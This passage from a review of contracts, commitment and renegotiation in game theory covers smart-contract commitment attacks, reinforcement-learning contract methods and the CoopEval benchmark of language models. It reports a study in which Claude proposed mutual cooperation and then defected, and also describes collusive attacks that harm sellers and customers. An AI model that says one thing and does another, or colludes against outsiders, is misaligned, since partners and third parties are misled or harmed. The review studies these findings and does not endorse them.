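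The same thing can happen if C cannot see A's offer. After an offer of 1, B would ask C for 0.5 in return for accepting. But B would also like to make that request after an offer of 3, which it would accept anyway, and it cannot prove to C which offer it received. C expects A to have offered 3, so it turns B down. The contract then stays in place, B refuses the offer of 1, and A does better by offering 3.

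This protection depends on the game. Gerratana and Koçkesen also study a game in which A chooses L or R and B then wants to match A's choice, though B would rather they both chose R. B could promise to pay C a penalty if B plays L, so that A expects B to play R and therefore plays R. But if A plays L, B can offer C a small payment to waive the penalty. B would gain from this only if A had played L, so C can believe that A did and accept the offer. The contract therefore does not commit B to anything.

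Bensaid and Gary-Bobo describe another obstacle to renegotiation. If the parties cannot transfer payoff to each other, one may have no way to compensate the other for changing the contract, so the original terms can stay in effect.

*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models a firm that publicly announces its contract with an agent but may secretly renegotiate it afterwards. The agent then learns something that affects its payoff and can quit before competing with a rival firm's agent. The announcement can still matter, even though the rival knows that the real terms may differ, because the announced contract applies if the secret talks fail and can therefore influence their result.

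Whether this amounts to a commitment depends partly on whether an agent responds to a higher action by its rival by raising its own, as firms often do with prices, or by lowering it, as they often do with quantities. It also depends on whether the rival's action directly helps or harms the firm. Caillaud and colleagues also found that, in their model, the commitment exists only if renegotiation is possible.

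Players who contract with each other may renegotiate if the contract destroys payoff. Suppose a defector in the prisoner's dilemma loses 1.5 and nobody receives it. If B defects while A cooperates, B ends with −1.5 and A with −3. Cancelling the penalty would save 1.5, so B can offer A half of the saving to agree to cancel. B would then end with −0.75, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation, so the penalty no longer deters B. A penalty above 2 would still deter defection if the players always split the saving equally, because B would have to pay A more than it gained by defecting. But if A will agree to cancel for almost nothing, no penalty is large enough to deter B.

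A payment from the defector to the other player does not have this problem. If B owes A 1.5, cancelling the debt would cost A exactly what it saves B. The players would gain nothing jointly, so A insists on the payment.

The promises to destroy payoff that Geffner and colleagues allow work only if nobody can call them off, so they are riskier than transfers if the players can reopen their agreement. The same is true of a device that burns B's crops and also lowers A's payoff, because both players would prefer to leave the crops alone once B has refused to pay.

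Renegotiation does not arise in the reinforcement-learning contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, because a signed contract applies for the whole game. The works on renegotiation discussed here are all theoretical and do not show whether learning agents would find and exploit the opportunities they describe.

### The advantage of committing first

Preventing renegotiation makes promises more reliable, but it does the same for threats. A version of Chicken, the game with the two drivers, shows who benefits:

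| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can commit, there are two equilibria in which one swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each chooses at random with equal chances and gets 2 on average. Suppose A can lock its steering wheel in full view of B. B then has to swerve, so A gets 4 and B gets 1. That is 2 more for A and 1 less for B than in the random equilibrium. The total is 5, but it would be 6 if both swerved.

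If B locks its wheel first, the payoffs are reversed, and if both lock at the same moment, they crash. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, asked which player would take this risk. In their model, two firms choose how much to produce, and each can commit early or wait. Committing early is riskier for the firm with higher costs, so they conclude that only the firm with lower costs will do it.

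Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that if only one player, the leader, can commit to a mixed strategy, the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, except in degenerate games. The follower has no such guarantee, as B's payoff of 1 shows.

An early commitment can also distort a contract that the players sign later. Without commitments, A and B could agree that a driver who goes straight pays 1.5 to one who swerves. Swerving would then be dominant, and each would get 3. But if A has already locked its wheel, A will get 4 if the talks fail, and B will get only 1. A will therefore unlock the wheel only for a contract that gives it at least 4 of the available 6, which leaves B with 2 at most. The outcome is efficient, but A has obtained a larger share by making a commitment that it later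 gives up.

### Self-executing threats

Computer programs can make it easy to commit in this way. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. Once the program is deployed, its creator no longer controls how it runs, and anyone can read it. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models deploying a smart contract as a player removing some of their own future moves before the game begins.

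*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) presents its simplest kind of example as a story. B has a coin and can give it to A or keep it. A can then trigger a nuclear war that destroys them both. A would never do this, so B keeps the coin. But if A first deploys a contract that starts the war automatically unless B hands over the coin, B has to give it up. A then gets a payoff of 1 and B gets 0, instead of the reverse, and the war does not happen.

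When both players can deploy contracts, the contract of the first player, A, can depend on that of the second player, B. A can threaten war unless B deploys a particular contract, such as one that binds B to hand over the coin. Like Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma, A's contract only has to compare texts to check whether B has deployed exactly the contract A demanded.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. But the best contract can be hard to find. The number of possible contracts grows exponentially with the size of the game, and they prove that finding the equilibrium is computationally intractable in general. An algorithm can find it quickly when there are two contracts and players can see all earlier moves, so the difficulty offers little protection in simple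 games. An attacker also doesn't need the best contract, only a profitable one, which may be easier to find.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can deploy such contracts, in any order. They prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. Checking for resilience is hard in general, but easy in two-player games where both players can see all earlier moves.

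Small differences in design can decide whether an arrangement is resilient. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two programs that hold a buyer's money until a seller delivers. In the first, both parties pay a deposit, and the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item. If the buyer rejects the delivery, the program compares the item with the fingerprint. A buyer who rejects the correct item loses both the price and the deposit.

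Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and the deposit is 3. In an honest sale, the buyer gains 4. But the seller can deploy a contract that withholds the item unless the buyer commits to wrongly rejecting it. If the buyer complies, it gets the item but loses both the price and the deposit, so it gains only 1. If it refuses, it gets its money back but gains nothing, so the buyer complies.

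The seller receives 6 in both cases, so it gains nothing from the attack. The result relies on the assumption that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to harm others. The attack also requires the buyer to be able to commit, because a buyer free to choose after receiving the item would accept it.

The second program calls on an outside judge when the parties disagree. The seller can contest a false complaint by putting up a deposit, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits money. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design is resilient as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time and the deposit equals the price.

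### When the contract harms an outsider

Several players can also use commitments together against someone who has no say in them. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes such an attack on a seller of identical items. With two items and three buyers who value an item at $6, $8 and $10, the $8 and $10 buyers would normally win by bidding just over $6. The three buyers would gain about $0, $2 and $4, and the seller would receive about $12.

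Now the third buyer deploys a contract that commits it to bid two cents if the other buyers have committed to bidding one cent each, and just over $6 otherwise. If they comply, the third buyer wins an item for two cents, and the others have an equal chance of winning the second item for one cent. The others then gain about $3 and $4 on average, compared with $0 and $2 in the normal auction, so both comply. The seller receives three cents. Total welfare, including the seller's, falls from $18 to $17 on average, because half the time the second item goes to the buyer who values it at $6 instead of the one who values it at $8.

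The attack requires the buyers' valuations to be fairly close together. A second buyer who valued the item at $14 would gain about $8 in the normal auction and only $7 on average in the lottery, so it would refuse. In larger auctions, the attacker can win over a few such buyers by guaranteeing each of them an item. If valuations are spread evenly over a range, the attack works with very high probability as long as buyers outnumber items by less than about 53%. This matters for blockchains such as Ethereum, which use similar auctions to decide whose transactions to process next. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that understanding these attacks may help to predict the behaviour of advanced AI systems with internet access, but their results are mathematical and they do not test learning agents.

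An ordinary payment contract is enough to fix prices. Suppose two shops with no costs share ten customers, each of whom would pay up to $5 for one item. If both shops charge $4, each earns $20. If only one cuts its price to $3, it wins all ten customers and earns $30. If both charge $3, each earns $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting is defection. A contract that makes a lone undercutter pay the other shop $16 makes charging $4 the dominant strategy. Each shop then earns $5 more than if both charged $3, and the customers together pay $10 more.

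This contract is a success if welfare is defined as the sum of the players' payoffs, because the customers are not players. They also have no right to refuse it. If some customers were willing to pay at most $3.50, they would stop buying, and customers would lose more than the shops gained.

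## What reinforcement learners do with contracts

The theorems in the previous sections assume players can work out how everyone would behave under any contract they might sign. Reinforcement learners start without this knowledge and find out what a contract is worth by playing under it. Its worth changes as the other agents learn.

### Why learners turn down good contracts

Suppose two untrained agents play the prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences and choose their moves at random. The four outcomes are equally likely, so each agent gets −1.5 on average. Under the contract that makes a lone defector pay 1.5, each agent pays as often as it is paid, so its average is still −1.5 and signing seems to make no difference. If the proposer also asks for a signing payment, signing only lowers the other agent's average reward while play is random, so that agent learns to refuse.

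More practice without the contract does not help. Two agents that have learned to defect get −2 each, and they would get the same under the contract if they kept defecting. The contract raises their payoffs to −1 each only after both learn to cooperate under it, which they cannot do while they refuse it.

If everyone has to consent, the problem gets worse as the group grows. When seven agents each accept at random with probability one half, a proposal from an eighth takes effect less than 1% of the time.

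Hughes and colleagues describe a harsher version of this problem, in which an agent that breaks a contract loses some of its reward. Agents that still move at random often break their contracts, so they learn that signing leads to punishment. By the time they play well enough to keep a contract, they have stopped offering them.

### How MOCA separates playing from signing

Christoffersen and colleagues developed a training method called MOCA, short for Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, to get around this problem. It has two stages.

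In the first stage, which takes up nine-tenths of training, the training program draws a contract at random and imposes it, so the agents don't propose or refuse anything. Each agent observes the terms along with the state of the game, so it can learn to play differently under different contracts. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent trains for many possible reward functions at once.

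In the second stage, the program freezes how the agents play and trains only their proposals and acceptances. Because play no longer changes, each contract has a stable value for each agent, which the agent can estimate from experience. This order follows the backward reasoning behind subgame-perfect equilibrium, since the agents learn how to play after signing a contract before they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

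In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the program might draw payments between 0 and 3. Well-trained agents would defect when the payment is below 1 and cooperate when it is above 1. In the second stage, the proposer would find that any payment above 1 gives it a payoff of −1 instead of −2, and the other agent would find the same when deciding whether to accept.

During training, Christoffersen and colleagues sampled only two agents to decide whether to accept a contract, even in larger groups. This makes it easier for contracts to take effect, but it makes the experiments a weaker test of the rule that every player must agree.

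### Five games and their contracts

The experiments covered two single-move games and three that run over many steps. One of the longer games is Cleanup, with its apples and dirty river. In Harvest, agents also eat apples, but the apples grow back faster when more remain nearby. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if all of them do, the orchard goes bare. In Emergency Merge, several cars and an ambulance approach a point where the road narrows. Every driver wants to get through quickly, but a delay is far worse for the ambulance than for the cars.

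| Game | What selfish agents tend to do | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | A defector pays the others |
| Public Goods | Keep their money out of the common pot | An agent pays the others for what it holds back |
| Harvest | Eat apples faster than they grow back | An agent pays the others for eating an apple with few apples around it |
| Cleanup | Leave the river dirty | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes |
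| Emergency Merge | Hold up the ambulance | The ambulance pays the cars for staying behind it |

In each game, the agents bargained over a single number that set the size of the payment.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared MOCA with four alternatives. In selfish training, each agent maximised its own reward without contracts. A second version let agents give each other gifts during play, which in theory cannot resolve a one-shot dilemma. In joint training, a single learner controlled all the agents and maximised their total reward. In plain contracting, agents learned to propose contracts, accept them and play the game all at the same time. Plain contracting is the most informative comparison because the game and the available contracts are the same as in MOCA and only the training differs.

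The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs each. MOCA outperformed the other methods in most settings, but not in Public Goods or in Harvest with two agents. Two agents may eat too few apples to exhaust the orchard, which would leave little for a contract to improve.

The paper presents these results as bar charts without exact figures, making small differences between methods hard to judge. It also gives two training lengths for the longer games, 10 million steps in the text and 5 million in a chart, so it is unclear how much experience the agents needed.

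### The designers chose the terms

The contracts in the table already contain much of the solution. The Harvest contract, for example, specifies which apples to leave alone, so the agents only had to find a price that would make them do it. Wyse and colleagues describe this line of work as using simplified sets of contracts in which agents bargain only over the parameter of a fixed contract.

Simple contracts give agents less to search through, but a richer set of contracts allows higher welfare. Haupt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. If a designer allows ten possible amounts for each payment, a contract with one payment has ten versions, while a contract with a separate payment for each of the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma has 10,000. MOCA would have to draw enough of these at random for the agents to learn how to play under all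 of them.

A later experiment suggests that MOCA's results depend heavily on the choice of contracts. For *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and colleagues ran the published MOCA code ten times on a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original. Contrary to Christoffersen and colleagues' findings, the agents settled on mutual defection after a few iterations. Zhu and colleagues explain that MOCA did not find a contract all the agents would accept without a specific choice of contracts and hand-crafted rules. If they are right, the result is evidence that MOCA depends on its designers' choices, not that payment contracts are worse than other kinds.

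### Learning to form alliances

In 2020, Hughes and colleagues trained agents to make action contracts. In their main game, Gifting, three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a payoff of 1, which tied winners share equally.

Giving away a chip helps a rival, so it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to throw all their chips away and get 1/3 each. Two players who exchanged chips would beat the third and get 1/2 each, but each would be tempted to take the other's chips and give nothing back. Ordinary reinforcement learners did not learn to exchange chips with each other and ended up throwing them away. But when Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied the first player's gifts, the first player learned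 to give.

Contracts let players rely on each other's promises. At each step, a player could offer a contract by naming a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two players made matching offers, the game blocked all their other moves, so both had to do what they had promised. Two agents that could make contracts consistently shared the win against a third that could not. When all three could make contracts, their rewards fluctuated throughout training as they competed for a place in the winning pair.

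These contracts moved payoff from the excluded player to the allies without raising welfare, since the total payoff in Gifting is always 1. A price-fixing contract similarly moves money from customers to shops.

In a second version, agents had six steps to carry out a promised action and lost 1 if they failed. Hughes and colleagues used a "trembling hand" to keep agents from learning never to sign. During training, the program regularly picked a random contract for two agents and made each propose it with a probability of at least one half, so the agents kept experiencing contracts while their play improved. The random contracts in MOCA's first stage serve the same purpose, but MOCA trains signing only after play has settled.

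The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, which they were already doing, and later discovered contracts to exchange them. They gave fewer chips than under contracts that blocked other moves. Hughes and colleagues suggest this was because agents did not always keep their promises, so some of the original fear and greed remained.

### Committing to the next move

The method in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also works without payments, but agents don't have to make identical offers. At each step, every agent announces an action it is willing to take. After seeing all the announcements, each agent decides whether to commit. If they all commit, the program carries out the announced actions. If anyone declines, they all choose their actions freely.

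Reinforcement learners usually treat other agents as part of the environment. In differentiable commitment learning, an agent also calculates how changing its own proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can then learn that its partner will commit if it proposes to cooperate but not if it proposes to defect. Depending on the version of the method, agents either have direct access to each other's policies during training or estimate them from what they observe. Estimating the policies led to larger swings in the prisoner's dilemma before the agents settled on cooperation.

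Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under these rules, so selfish agents may never find the better equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues therefore added an optional training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. Agents can still reject any proposal, but the penalty gives them a direct reason to look for offers that suit everyone, which self-interest alone would not.

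In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. Their total payoff was −2, compared with −4 for MOCA and for agents trained without contracts. Zhu and colleagues also tested the mediators of Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, which learn to make moves for agents that delegate to them. A mediator that only maximised welfare came second. One that also had to give the agents an incentive to follow it did not settle on either cooperation or defection.

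In a second game with the same dilemma, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four cells and play for 16 steps. At every step, an agent earns 1 for each cell it has advanced from its starting point, and the other agent loses 2. Their combined reward is highest when both stay at their starting points and get 0. The agents with commitments gradually learned to do this, while those trained by the other methods did not.

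In a third game, no agreement about moves in a single round can benefit both players. If they make the same move, both get 0. If they make different moves, the aggressive player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, and the agents learned to take turns being aggressive, which earns each of them 1 point every two rounds. Players who could transfer payoff would not need to take turns. If the player who gets 2 paid the other 1.5, both would gain 0.5 every round.

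Zhu and colleagues also tested larger groups, using the version with the training penalty. Their public goods game works like the one in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, where the common pot grows by half, except that agents get 0 if nobody contributes. The highest possible total is therefore half the number of agents. These are averages over five runs:

| Agents | Proposals that all agents accepted | Total welfare | Highest possible welfare |
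|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5 |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agreement stays above 99% as groups grow, but welfare falls from almost 100% of the maximum with two or three agents to 80% with five and 73% with ten. They conclude from the agreement rate that the method scales well, but the plans that larger groups agreed on were often not the best available. With five agents, welfare is about what four contributions would produce. If four agents contribute and one does not, each contributor gains 0.2 and the free-rider gains 1.2, so all five have reason to accept because they do better than with no contributions.

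Training time also rose, from 4 hours with two agents to 32 hours with ten. The number of possible joint proposals grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has two moves, two agents have 4 possible joint proposals and ten have 1,024.

### An outsider who learns what to pay

An outsider can learn which payments to offer the agents, instead of leaving them to negotiate. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) call this outsider the principal, a term from the economics of employment. One of their examples is a navigation app that benefits when drivers explore new routes. The principal can pay agents but cannot fine them, so they lose nothing by accepting, and the method needs no stage in which they can refuse.

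Cooperation is more expensive when a principal can pay players but cannot fine them. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who agree to fine defectors pay nothing as long as neither defects. A principal who cannot impose fines has to pay each cooperator at least 1 to offset the temptation to defect, or at least 2 in total when both cooperate.

The principal starts with arbitrary payments, such as zero, and the agent learns its best response to them. The principal then finds the best payments given that response. To do this, it chooses an action to recommend and calculates the cheapest payments that make that action the agent's best choice. The agent adapts to the new payments, and the process repeats. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in a game with T steps, this procedure reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. Each round settles what both will do one step further back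 from the end of the game.

The method also works when the principal cannot see what the agent did. Ivanov and colleagues give an example in which the agent can make an effort that costs it 0.8. Effort leads to a good outcome 90% of the time, while idleness does so 10% of the time. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal, who sees only the outcome. In a one-step game, the principal has to pay at least 1 for a good outcome, because effort then raises the agent's expected pay by 0.8, the cost of the effort. The principal pays 0.9 on average and keeps 0.5. If it could see the effort, it could pay 0.8 for it and keep 0.6.

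When there are several agents, Ivanov and colleagues assume that the principal can see every action. They also require the payments to make the recommended action best for each agent whatever the others do. Without this requirement, independent learners might settle on an equilibrium that the principal did not intend.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. Selfish agents take each other's coins, although both would earn more if neither did. After training the principal, the researchers trained new agents from scratch under the payments it had learned to offer. These agents reached nearly the highest possible welfare and followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states. The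 principal's payments came to just over 30% of the welfare the agents earned from coins.

A simpler scheme, which people had written in advance, spent the same share of welfare but divided it without regard to what was happening on the grid. In this game, it achieved much lower welfare than the principal that learned when to pay, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others. However, the principal had access to the agents' estimates of their future rewards during training, which separate companies might not want to share. On a smaller grid, it also had to add small extra payments to keep the agents from deviating.

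More recent work tries to compute such payments directly. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) uses a component that calculates how agents would play in equilibrium, so that a designer can adjust the payments and calculate the effect on the outcome. In one application, a principal sees only an outcome that depends on several agents' actions, a case that Ivanov and colleagues leave out. The 2026 paper's researchers knew of no earlier practical algorithm for designing contracts for several agents. Their component returns a single equilibrium for each game, which makes the design problem well defined, but agents that learn by trial and error might settle on a different one.

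### Agents that write their own terms

*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to do without a fixed list of contracts. It used language models instead of reinforcement learners, adapting Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by prompting a language model. Two agents negotiated a contract in ordinary English, then revised their behaviour using their own feedback and a judge's.

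In one task, two agents mined iron and diamonds that were worth different amounts to each of them. In a published negotiation, the agents, named Gizmo and Glitch, quickly agreed that Gizmo would take the iron, worth 48 emeralds to it, and Glitch would take the diamonds, worth 30 to it. They then bargained over how much Gizmo should pay Glitch. A payment of 9 would have given each agent 39. Glitch argued that diamonds took more effort to mine, and they settled on 11, which left Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41. During the bargaining, Glitch failed to subtract the payment from Gizmo's total and proposed 14 as an equal split, although it would have left Gizmo with 34 and Glitch with 44.

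Yocum and colleagues report two contracts for this task. Both led to the highest possible total, while agents without a contract divided the ore less efficiently. In a second task, which resembled Cleanup, mushrooms grew back only if the agents kept slime out of a river. Both contracts reported for it improved on play without one. The better contract gave each agent a permanent job. The agents also agreed to the other, although it made them lose time by swapping jobs regularly. The experiment shows that agents can write useful terms for themselves, but with only two contracts reported for each task, it gives little idea of how often they do.

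## What language models do when offered payment contracts

The Minecraft negotiations produced four contracts, too few to show how often language models write good ones. CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, covers more than 50,000 decisions by six models and compares contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation in the same games.

### How the experiment worked

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning before answering. They played four one-shot games described earlier: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the trust game and the three-player public goods game. Every combination of models played each game three times. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The moves had neutral labels such as A0 and A1, so the word "cooperate" could not influence the choice. Each model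 assigned a probability to every move, and a program then used those probabilities to draw the move.

In the contract condition, each model first proposed a contract by naming one whole number for every move. A player whose move has a positive number collects that many points from the others, and a player whose move has a negative number pays them. If every player signed the contract that won the approval vote described earlier, the program applied its payments automatically.

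These contracts are narrower than those in the theorems because the payment for each action is the same for every player and does not depend on what the others do. They can still make cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. In CoopEval's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0, so a charge of 2 for defecting is enough.

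### How contracts compared with the alternatives

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that players get 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column of the table gives their averages over the four games, and the other columns give their results for each game, converted to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
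|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, shorter records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and could see their new partner's recent games. The longer records also covered the games of that partner's earlier partners.

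The theorem behind the benchmark shows that cooperation is possible in equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts may be easier to use because they state explicitly how the incentives have changed. With reputation, a model has to predict a partner's behaviour from its history. The longer records contained more relevant information but led to less cooperation. Tewolde cautions that other versions of these mechanisms could produce a different ranking. The reputation systems, for example, gave players no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour.

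Contracts score higher than mediators almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, the two scores differ by less than 0.05, and repetition does better than both in the trust game. With a mediator, full cooperation in the public goods game requires all three players to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not. A signed contract can make contributing the best move for each player whatever the other two do. The overall gap between contracts and mediators is also only slightly larger than the reported uncertainty, so the evidence that contracts beat mediators is much weaker than the evidence that they beat reputation.

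### The contracts that models proposed

Tewolde and colleagues checked whether each proposed contract would make cooperation weakly dominant, meaning never worse than any other move and sometimes better. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals met this test. A player in that game gains only half a point by keeping its unit, and payments had to be whole numbers, so any payment that favoured contributors was large enough to outweigh that gain.

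The success rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 81%. A player gains 1 point by defecting, so the contract has to make cooperating at least 2 points more attractive. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the shortfall to Qwen3-30B, whose contracts made mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium but not weakly dominant. With these payoffs, that happens only if the payment is exactly 1, which leaves players indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

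The traveler's dilemma has four possible prices, so a contract has more ways to fail. Paying 1 point to a seller who charges $5 is enough to stop it from undercutting a rival who also charges $5. But it takes 3 points to make $5 at least as good as every other price, whatever the rival charges. Claude's contracts for this game usually met only the weaker standard.

The trust game was harder still. Between 50% and 67% of each model's contracts worked, except for Claude's, which worked 83% of the time. One possible reason is that the contract needs a payment of at least 10, because the second player gains 10 by keeping the returns on an investment instead of sharing them. A payment of 2 or 3, which would solve any of the other games, is too small. The contract also had to charge the first player the same amount for not investing, even though only the second player is tempted to cheat. Wyse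 and colleagues also found that language models performed poorly in asymmetric settings, though in a different task.

One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the players could choose it over worse ones. Except in the trust game, at least one contract won approval from every player 70% to 90% of the time. All the players signed the winning contract even more often.

### How a model can score above 1

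With contracts available, the two versions of Gemini averaged 1.06 and 1.14, more than they would have earned if everyone had always cooperated. They could do this by collecting payments from other players. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma charges 5 for defecting, and one player defects anyway. The cooperator gets 0 from the game and 5 from the contract, for a total of 5, or 4 on the rescaled measure. The defector gets 3 from the game and pays 5, for a total of −2, or −3 on the rescaled measure. Their rescaled average is 0.5, the same as it would be without the payment.

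Payments cancel out in the average over all models, so that average measures how much they cooperated. An individual model's score also depends, sometimes heavily, on what it paid and collected. Claude, for example, averaged only 0.56 with contracts, mostly because of the public goods game, where it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. It averaged about 0.85 in the other three games. The spread of the results suggests that most of its losses came from one of the three repetitions.

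Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Under a contract that rewards contributors, a contributor collects at least as much as it pays, so Claude cannot have lost points through the contract's payments by contributing. It must have lost points by contributing under contracts that rewarded the wrong move, or by paying for free-riding. A model that signs a contract and then cooperates out of habit, without checking which move the contract rewards, can lose points.

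### What happens when better-scoring models spread

The averages so far weight all six models equally, but in practice, people might switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that score well become more common. The simulation changes each model's share of the population but not the model itself.

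All the models start with equal shares. At each step, the simulation calculates each model's average payoff u against the current mix, multiplies the model's share by e^(0.1u), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If one model earns one point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step. Over 1,000 steps, even small differences in payoff can reduce a model's share almost to zero.

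Without any mechanism, defectors earn more than cooperators. GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, nearly disappears, and the average score falls from 0.07 to 0.02. With a mechanism, the same process favours cooperation, and the average rises to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with mediators or contracts. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for the reputation mechanism because partners changed constantly, which made it impossible to calculate how each pair of models would score together.

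The scores rise because models that use a mechanism badly earn less under it. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes failed to delegate to a mediator because it tended to randomise. As such models become rarer, the others more often meet partners who sign, delegate or return a favour, which makes cooperation even more profitable. Scores under mediators catch up with those under contracts because the models that often failed to delegate are almost gone.

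Selection can also remove a model that did well at first. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest. A model can profit from other players' mistakes only while those players are still common. For the same reason, the population as a whole cannot stay above 1.

The simulation shows that some of the six models cooperate almost perfectly with each other, and that users who care only about payoffs would have reason to choose them. A final score near 1 does not mean that every model learned to cooperate, since GPT-4o would still score only 0.37 against the final population with contracts.

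### A game that contracts did not fix

Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in that game. Each player gets 5 if both hunt the stag. With contracts available, four of the models averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged about 3.5. Without contracts, Qwen3-30B scored about the same and GPT-4o only slightly lower. Both scored above 4.3 when the game was repeated and above 4.6 with mediators.

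Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. A player has to propose payments, compare the proposals, decide whether to sign and then work out its best move under the new payoffs. The players in the stag hunt only needed to expect each other to cooperate. Complexity may be a larger obstacle in games that take more than a few lines to describe.

### What the models' stated reasons add

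Five of the six models wrote out their reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label this reasoning using 15 categories, such as trust, reciprocity and concern for the group's total payoff. Under every mechanism, the most common justifications for cooperating were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Trust was common only under the repetition and reputation mechanisms. This fits the theory, because a good payment contract makes cooperation worthwhile without trust.

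However, the evidence is weak. The models were prompted to maximise their own points, so they may simply have repeated the instruction. One of the models that played also produced the labels. For contracts, the labels cover only the final move, so they do not show why a model proposed particular terms or agreed to sign them.

What a model says can also conflict with what it does. In one example from *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies between language models, Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. These statements were messages to another player rather than private reasoning, and a model might use such messages to mislead. But the second example suggests a model may also be confused about what its own move means.

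### Newer models and richer settings

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment with nine models, most of them newer, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without a mechanism, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma. This supports CoopEval's starting point, but they did not rerun the contracts, so the contract scores still come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

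How much models cooperate without a contract may also depend on the prompt. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that twelve models either never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or cooperated far more than people do. A contract can increase cooperation less when models already cooperate without one.

Kundu and colleagues also tested an alternative without payments, in which they told each model how similar its partner was to it, as a score from 0% to 100%. Most models cooperated more as the score rose, and the most successful version recovered about 80% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the result for contracts. However, some models also cooperated when the score came from comparing random coin tosses. A payment contract, by contrast, gives players a reason to cooperate even if they have nothing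 in common.

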